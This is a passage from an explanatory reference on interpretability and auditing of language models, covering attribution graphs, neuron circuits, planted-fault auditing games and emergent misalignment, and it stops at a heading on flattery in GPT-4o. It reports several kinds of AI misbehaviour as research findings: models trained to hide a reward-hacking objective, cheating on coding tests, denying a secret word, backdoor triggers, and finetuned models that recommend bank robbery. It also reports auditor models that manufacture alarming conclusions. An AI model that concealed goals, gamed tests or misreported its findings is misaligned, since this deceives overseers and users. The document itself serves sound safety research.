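| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
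| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Most of these neurons probably have little to do with any given question an engineer asks, such as why the model named the wrong city, but someone still has to find the few that do. The largest Gemma model uses 286,000 neurons to produce a single token. A person reading one neuron's label per second would need more than three days to get through them, and would then have to work out how they combine.

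## Tracing one behaviour through a whole language model

An engineer who wants to know why a model named the wrong city has to find the few components that mattered and work out how they combined. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for doing both. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and demonstrates it mostly on a small 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from the prompt to a single next token.

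### Building an attribution graph

The researchers start by training a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rewrites the activations at one point in the model, but a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it replaces a step of the computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

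z(k) = f(E(k)·x(k))

ŷ(k) = D(1,k)·z(1) + D(2,k)·z(2) + … + D(k,k)·z(k)

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, z(k) holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(k) is the predicted MLP output. The function f sets values below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts E and D so that ŷ is close to the real MLP outputs and few features are active. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

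The substitute is not accurate enough on its own. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the model on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest tokens. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record how far each predicted MLP output is from the real one, and add the difference back as an "error node". They also record and hold fixed the attention pattern (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream. The corrected substitute gives exactly the model's output on that prompt.

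Holding these things fixed also makes the direct effects between features linear:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight is the sum over all direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. For example, if a feature for saying "Austin" gets 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for saying a capital, and −1 from everything else, its total input is 4.

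Even a short prompt can have millions of such connections, so the researchers delete the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can still remain, and the researchers sort related features into groups by hand.

The graph is a hypothesis, because the substitute may reach the same output by different steps than the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original model, often to the negative of their normal values, and check whether other groups and the output respond as the graph predicts. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed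 the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic makes a good test because researchers can try every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see which sums activated each feature. They then traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95.

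The graph has several parallel paths. On one, features for the rough size of the two numbers lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". On another, features for the last digits lead to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and then to "the sum ends in 5". A path of intermediate precision also contributes. Together, the estimate and the last digit determine the answer, because 95 is 3 away from 92 and the next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

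The features that combine the two numbers work like entries in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers a and b directly has an input of the form

p(a) + q(b) + c

Suppose such a feature were active exactly when the sum is 5. It would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the inputs p(1) + q(4) + c and p(2) + q(3) + c would both be positive. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same terms, so together they have the same positive total, and at least one of them must be positive. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. A single step therefore can't detect a sum in general, and the table entries provide the additional step needed.

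The results of interventions mostly matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the last digit expected from adding 9 to 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, so the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

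Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got its answer. Its reply described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this version of the question shows the same parallel paths as before and no carrying. They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever circuits training produced. Some carrying could occur in the part of the computation that the graph leaves unexplained, but the interventions show that the parallel paths affect the answer, and the model's account omits them. An engineer who asks a model why it failed may likewise get a plausible but wrong explanation.

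The model also uses some of this machinery outside written sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 helps it date journal articles, which a list of sums would not reveal. The feature is active in academic references to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year 1995. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

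### What the graphs leave out

By their own rough judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and they say that even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of the loss comes from the transcoder. Its normalised reconstruction error, roughly the share of the MLP outputs that it fails to reproduce, was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. These errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which interrupt the tracing because they have no inputs and nobody can say what they represent. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest to error nodes. Tracing can work much less well on unusual inputs. Haiku refused a request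 for malware in scrambled spelling, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This is a serious weakness for diagnosis, since people often need to explain what a model did with a strange input.

Fixed attention causes a different kind of gap. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it, because the graph takes the attention pattern as given. Researchers already knew the reason from simpler models. Certain attention heads attend to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current word. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed little more than that the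 answer was B because there was a B in the list.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs four months later. How strongly one position attends to another depends on the features at both, so it is natural to explain attention in terms of pairs of features. With 235 active features at each position, there can be about 55,000 feature pairs for one attention head and one pair of positions.

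The graphs also show only active features, but a model's behaviour can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining a confident wrong answer therefore requires explaining why these features were inactive. The researchers found these features only by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

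The evidence on whether the connections in the graphs are real is mixed. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected substitute and in the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The graphs are therefore most reliable for short steps, and long chains need their own tests. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit using this method could well miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

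### Circuits made of neurons

If the substitute causes so much trouble, an obvious remedy is to trace the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, mainly on subject-verb agreement. In one type of sentence, for example, the model sees "The secretaries near the cars" and has to prefer "have" to "has". They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the gap between the two verbs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and fixed all the others at their average values. They then measured

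faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no neurons) / (gap with the full model − gap with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with no neurons and 4.8 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit at its average, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

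About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. A neuron counts separately at each token, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million to choose from. Earlier studies found that neuron circuits were much larger than SAE feature circuits, and Arora and colleagues identify two reasons. Those studies measured the MLP layer's output, which combines the neurons' contributions, instead of the individual neurons. This alone made circuits about 100 times larger. The studies also used a noisier method to estimate each unit's effect.

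Arora and colleagues' circuit has 100 neurons, while inneratom-ai found that an 8-billion-parameter Granite model needs 170,000 per token to keep its predictions nearly intact, but the two tests measure different things. The circuit only has to reproduce the preference between two forms of a verb. The test holds the other neurons at their average over similar sentences, which preserves everything that singular and plural sentences have in common, including any signal that a verb comes next. Only MLP neurons can be removed, so attention works as usual. The result shows that the cause of one specific contrast can be small, which can help an engineer explain why the model chose one word over another, but it doesn't mean that 100 neurons produce the sentence.

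Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in Llama. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering them. This method doesn't require training a transcoder, and it has no error nodes. However, Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features clearly better than neurons on their own measures of interpretability and accuracy. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were, whereas Arora and colleagues selected them by their effect on the answer and compared them with SAEs.

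### From one token to a whole behaviour

An attribution graph explains why a model produced one token after one prompt. People usually want to explain something larger, such as why a model gives bad medical advice or why it deleted a file after an hour of work.

The simpler difficulty is that a long answer needs many graphs. A 500-token answer has 500, one for each token, and each treats the earlier tokens as given. The graph for a bad conclusion may lead back only to a mistaken sentence the model wrote earlier, and the cause of that sentence is in other graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours. At that rate, a full answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours. An engineer would study only the decisive tokens, but the method succeeds only a quarter of the time. If three tokens were decisive and the chances were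 independent, all three would have satisfying graphs in only one of 64 cases. Models also choose tokens partly at random, so a graph can explain why a token was likely but not why the model chose it.

Generalising over inputs is harder. Combining graphs from many prompts may not work, because correct explanations of single cases can conflict. The counting network from the beginning of this reference is a small example. It computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2.

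| Inputs that are on | Active neurons | Formula for y in this case | Effect of x1 on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 only | h1 | x1 + x2 | +1 |
| both | h1 and h2 | 2 − x1 − x2 | −1 |

Both rows are exact, but a reader would conclude from the first that x1 raises the output and from the second that x1 lowers it. Their average is zero, as if x1 had no effect. Someone who had only graphs of the first kind would never see h2 and would predict an output of 2 when both inputs are on. The separate graphs leave out the threshold of h2, which determines when each graph applies.

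We can write down the rule for a small network, but the rule for a large one may have no short form. In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, a mathematician asks whether we could cover all the relevant data with small regions, each with a valid explanation, and still have no explanation of the whole. Nobody has shown that this happens in language models, but the results so far don't rule it out.

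A replication by another team shows how much the results of tracing can depend on the prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test of GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons in this model that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's transcoder matched the model's next token 59% of the time, and the graph for 1711 contained understandable features that promote later years. But when Goodfire varied the starting year, some of these features hardly responded, and would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature affected the output only for starting years from 06 to 14. The components in the graph for 1711 suit that year, and differ from the more general mechanism that earlier researchers had found in the neurons.

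Features can also be too specific to match across graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders made features even narrower. So two prompts may rely on the same mechanism even though their graphs share few nodes.

The alternative is to skip the individual prompts and read the weights between features, which are the same for every input. Ameisen and colleagues tried this too. It worked for addition after they restricted the analysis to features that are active on sums, and most of the connections made sense. Across the whole model, it mostly failed, partly because of interference weights between features that are never active together. To filter these out, they rescaled each weight V from feature i to feature j by how often the two are active together:

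V × (average of ai·aj) / (average of aj)

This removes many meaningless connections, but it also removes some that matter. If feature i always silences feature j, then ai·aj is always zero, and the formula gives zero however strong the connection is. A general account of a model needs those connections because they determine what the model does not do. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should aim for interpretable units and connections that hold for every input, and that their own graphs fall short because they hold only locally.

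### Is full explanation a sensible aim?

By the end of 2025, some prominent researchers had stopped working towards that goal. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how SAEs performed on the practical task of detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model. To make the task difficult, the team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and made some harmful-looking texts innocent, for instance by asking only for a word count. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others with different disguises.

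They expected SAE features to do well on the new disguises, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. A linear probe trained directly on the activations was nearly perfect on the new disguises. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector with about 20 features fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

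The SAEs did help the team notice that one of its datasets had telltale formatting, such as requests that ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could also expose such problems. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

This experiment is better evidence about detection than about explanation. A probe can flag a harmful request without showing how the model arrived at its response, and someone has to decide in advance what the probe should look for. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, so the SAE had probably discarded information about harmful intent. This matters for tracing because transcoders are built on similar principles,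 and a graph made from them could lose the same kind of information.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change of direction for the team. It argues that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. The approximation errors of SAEs and similar methods show no sign of disappearing. Models increasingly work through long conversations and use tools, which makes their algorithms more complicated. And when an experimenter removes one component, others may compensate, so interventions give unclear results. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on safety, starts with the simplest method that might work, and measures progress on tasks with objective results. It still regards full reverse engineering as "one bet among several", but thinks an additional researcher would usually achieve more with the pragmatic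 approach.

Gao's essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the original aim. Gao led the work on weight-sparse models and cites it as evidence that circuits are becoming simpler and more faithful. Gao mainly argues that understanding the mechanism helps most when several hypotheses fit a model's outward behaviour equally well. The clock and pizza networks are an example. Google DeepMind sees no sign that weight-sparse models will become efficient enough to use for frontier models.

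Other critics object to how the pragmatists choose their work. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have planned the most important scientific discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's, by their expected benefits. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that research on a model's internals takes extra work. If it has to compete on results with methods that avoid this work, the projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they produce any understanding.

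The pragmatic approach partly answers this, because its tasks can test understanding. For example, Google DeepMind suggests using an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. This is a fair standard for diagnosing a particular failure, and an explanation that met it ought to satisfy both sides. It is less adequate for a claim that a model will never behave in some way, because that claim also covers untested inputs.

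## Finding causes in models with deliberately planted faults

An explanation is useful for diagnosis if it helps an investigator find the real cause of a fault. This is hard to test on naturally occurring faults, because usually nobody knows the cause beforehand. Some researchers have therefore trained faults into models on purpose, so that they can check an investigator's answer.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

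In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment of this kind, called an "auditing game". Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how its work was graded instead of doing the work well. They trained the model to hide this objective and gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

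To get around the concealment, Marks and colleagues also introduced the method of making the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. This may reveal the secret, because training a chat model to keep it may affect only the model's replies to the user.

Four teams are too few to measure how well such investigations work, because three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 99%. The same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer. Later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

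### Fifty-six models with known faults

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two ways. Some versions learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had the behaviour. These versions showed the behaviour when told that they were PRISM-4.

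Many of these models disclosed their planted behaviour when asked directly. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected the disclosures, had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. A stronger variant also penalised the original disclosures. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging disclosure produced 56 models.

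The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always talk to the faulty model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a judge model counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
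| Reports from Petri, an automated program for testing models | 30.9% |
| Many varied openings that the model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts for writing the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote the varied prompts. When the auditor wrote them itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. None of the three techniques requires access to the model's activations.

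Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped only on the easier targets. Among models given the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points for both kinds of model.

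Results for individual models were less one-sided. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. After seeing SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 15 runs by having the model continue varied plain text. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped to reveal this. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then found the behaviour in nearly every run.

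The auditor often had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code to fit the known tests. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these.

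These results therefore apply to tools used by one rather weak auditor. The SAE tool was also limited because it read features from 50 generic prompts, so it could easily miss a feature that becomes active only in the situation that triggers the fault. In another auditing game, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, conversation was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

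Describing a model's activations in words may also help auditors find the cause of a fault. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Auditing agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. The training rewards a description only for allowing an accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require it to be true, so auditors still have to check it by other means.

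All 56 models in AuditBench have a fault, so an auditor is not penalised for always suspecting one. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) encountered this problem when they tried to train better auditors. They first rewarded an auditor for findings that looked concerning, then tried a simple pass-or-fail reward on models with planted behaviours. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming results or to state conclusions they had not established.

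Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, but they also had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. The best auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. It varied one scenario after another and treated the answers as data, whereas auditors trained with a poor reward pressed the model to confess. The behaviours in this training were planted only through written instructions to the model, but the improvement carried over to AuditBench, where the planted behaviours are in the model's weights.

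### From bad car advice to bank robbery

In AuditBench, the training taught the behaviour that the auditor had to find. Sometimes training produces behaviour much broader than what it taught, which even someone who had read all the training data would not expect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset, in this case thousands of programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

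Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

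To find the mechanistic cause, they compared the model before and after finetuning. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its original training, and ran both versions of the model on 44 test questions. For each feature i they calculated

change(i) = average of z(i) after finetuning − average of z(i) before

They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and tested each by steering. To steer with a feature, they added a multiple s of its direction d(i) to the activations x at every token:

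x′ = x + s·d(i)

They kept the ten features that made the original model most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. They then steered the misaligned models with a negative s, and the misaligned answers became less common.

The strongest of the ten is active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the others have to do with sarcasm or fiction. They suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including bad ones, and that finetuning on bad advice strengthens such a character because this makes the bad advice more likely. The character's other habits are then strengthened too. There is independent support for this from some reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. After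 OpenAI rewarded these models for wrong answers, they sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

Subtracting the direction, which improves the misaligned models, is a more convincing test than adding it. Adding a direction linked to villains' speech would probably make any model sound like a villain, whether or not finetuning had used that direction. But subtraction with a large negative s pushes the model past neutral, perhaps towards unusual politeness, which could hide a fault with some other cause. The best additional evidence is that the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others across the finetuning datasets.

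*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether such features do more than describe what a misaligned model looks like. It extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists, then compares their effects with those of a random set of the same size. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the SAE comparison in four open models. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models and nearly restored normal behaviour in misaligned ones. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This connects the mechanistic cause to a training cause, and suggests that the model learned the character from such stories and that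 training on bad advice made it dominant.

No single feature reproduced the finetuned models' pattern of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature could produce such errors.

Wang and colleagues also found that the feature could give an early warning. They mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when only 5% was bad. However, they knew which feature to watch because they had already seen the misbehaviour. When they ranked features using only the finetuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An investigator would have to pick those four out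 of the 100, and couldn't test them by steering without questions that bring out the misbehaviour.

The fault was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, which they count as 120 examples (at four per step it would be 140). Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but that model wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the malicious character without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

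### Comparing the neurons

In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in its base version, instead of using an SAE. They could do this because finetuning starts from the base model's weights. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28, for example, has an obvious counterpart after finetuning, which it would not have in a model trained separately.

The researchers studied models with emergent misalignment, models with backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a certain trigger), and models with traits learned from seemingly unrelated data. They conclude that finetuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in the original training. If so, knowing what a neuron did in the base model gives an auditor a good clue to what a change in it means. This depends on neurons having readable functions, which is still disputed.

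They then ran a blind trial, described in 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. It used 68 finetuned models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and ten without. Some of the 58 had learned false facts or assumed the user's gender. Others gave hints about a secret word but denied it even when someone guessed it. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and investigated each of the 58 faulty models three times with each set of tools. It was right 40% of the time when it saw only the model's outputs. This rose to 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that finetuning had changed most, and to 75% when it had neuron readings as well.

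One of the models would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor identified it all three times when using neuron readings. This is the strongest case for examining a model's internals, because a trigger must leave some trace in the weights even if nobody thinks to try it.

Internal tools clearly helped here but were mostly disappointing in AuditBench. Some of the difference may be due to the much stronger auditor. The auditor here also had a comparison with the base model, whereas AuditBench's internal tools examined only the faulty model. Of the 35 percentage points gained, 21 came from steering along the changed directions, before the auditor had any neuron readings. I suspect the comparison matters more than whether the units are neurons or SAE features, but nobody has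 tested both kinds of unit in the same trial.

The clean models are a welcome addition, but there are only ten. Even if the auditor had reported no faults in them, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%.

### What a clean copy gives away

The counting network from the beginning of this reference shows how much an earlier version helps in finding a fault. Its output was y = h1 − 2·h2, which is 1 when exactly one input is on. If someone plants a fault by changing the −2 to −1, the output is also 1 when both inputs are on. Anyone who can compare the two versions will find the fault in seconds, because only one of the nine numbers differs. Without the original, nothing looks suspicious, because −1 is the correct weight for a network that detects whether at least one input is on.

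In a large model, finetuning can change almost every weight slightly, so the comparison has to be between features or neurons. But the planted changes are still simple. AuditBench and the neuron trial both used LoRA adapters, which leave each weight matrix W in place and add the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 8,000 rows and columns, it contains 64 million weights. AuditBench's adapters have a width of 64, so B and A together contain about one million numbers, and the change to W is confined to 64 directions. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow finetuning alters a small, readable part of a model, and warn that faults that develop more diffusely may be harder to find. Wang and colleagues give the same warning about their own study, because the training that companies give a model before release is longer and broader than a brief finetuning.

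Anthropic compares this approach to editing a new edition of an encyclopedia by checking only the new entries, since new errors could only have entered there. Emergent misalignment shows a weakness in the analogy. The villainous characters were already in the original model, the equivalent of the trusted old edition, and finetuning mainly made them more prominent. Comparing the two versions can reveal that these characters became more active, but it would miss a fault that was equally strong in both.

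Searching the new training data also has limits. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, finetuned a model on examples of cheating whose prompt said that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, close to the rate before finetuning. When they added four times as many clean examples that used an ordinary prompt, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%.

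The paper explains this with a simple regression. Suppose the model gives weight a to the task and weight b to the special prompt, and misbehaves in proportion to a + b when both are present. The bad examples always contain both, so they require only a + b = 1, and the model can put most of the weight on the task. The clean examples contain the task alone and require a = 0. Together, the two sets of examples force b = 1, so the special prompt becomes a trigger. An investigator who trained on the bad examples separately to check them would have found almost no effect.

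An auditor searching for a planted fault also knows that there is one to find. When a model might be sound, an unsuccessful search could mean either that it has no fault or that the auditor missed it. Suppose half of all models have a hidden fault and an auditor never accuses a sound one. If the auditor finds 75% of the faults, a model that passes still has a 20% chance of being faulty. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 22%, which would raise that chance to 44%.

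## How failures in deployed models were explained

Faults in released models are unintentional, so the developer first has to notice that something is wrong. It can then draw on resources that outside auditors usually lack, including the training data, the rewards, earlier versions of the model and a huge number of real conversations. Published incident reports show which of these resources developers have relied on.

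### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually thorough investigation of a minor fault. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No test score fell, but users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

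The increase was larger after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the prompt for one of them, Nerdy, asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the increase had come from a general internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

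The prompt explained some of this, but the habit was also growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was generally higher for the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

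That figure counts datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was. The comparison also doesn't isolate the word's effect, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways. Scoring the same answer twice, once with "goblin" and once with a plainer word in its place, would isolate that effect.

OpenAI still had to explain the third of goblin mentions that appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since this reward applied only when the prompt was present. It tracked the words over the course of training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though from a much lower starting point without it. OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, which can create a feedback loop that reinforces a verbal habit. A search of the examples used to train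 GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate.

OpenAI retired its Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction was never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question.

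GPT-5.5 is fairly good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, but it doesn't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused answers. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with only the reward or only the reused answers, and it doesn't report doing so.

Every step of this investigation used outputs, rewards or data. OpenAI mentions no neurons, features or circuits, so its account identifies a cause in training but not the mechanism inside the model. To explain why a reward under one prompt changed the answers under others, OpenAI says only that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays limited to the conditions in which it was rewarded. Its researchers had already studied a similar spread in 2025, when they found a "toxic persona" feature in models trained on bad advice. A similar search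 could have shown whether training had strengthened a single playful character that appeared with and without the prompt.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

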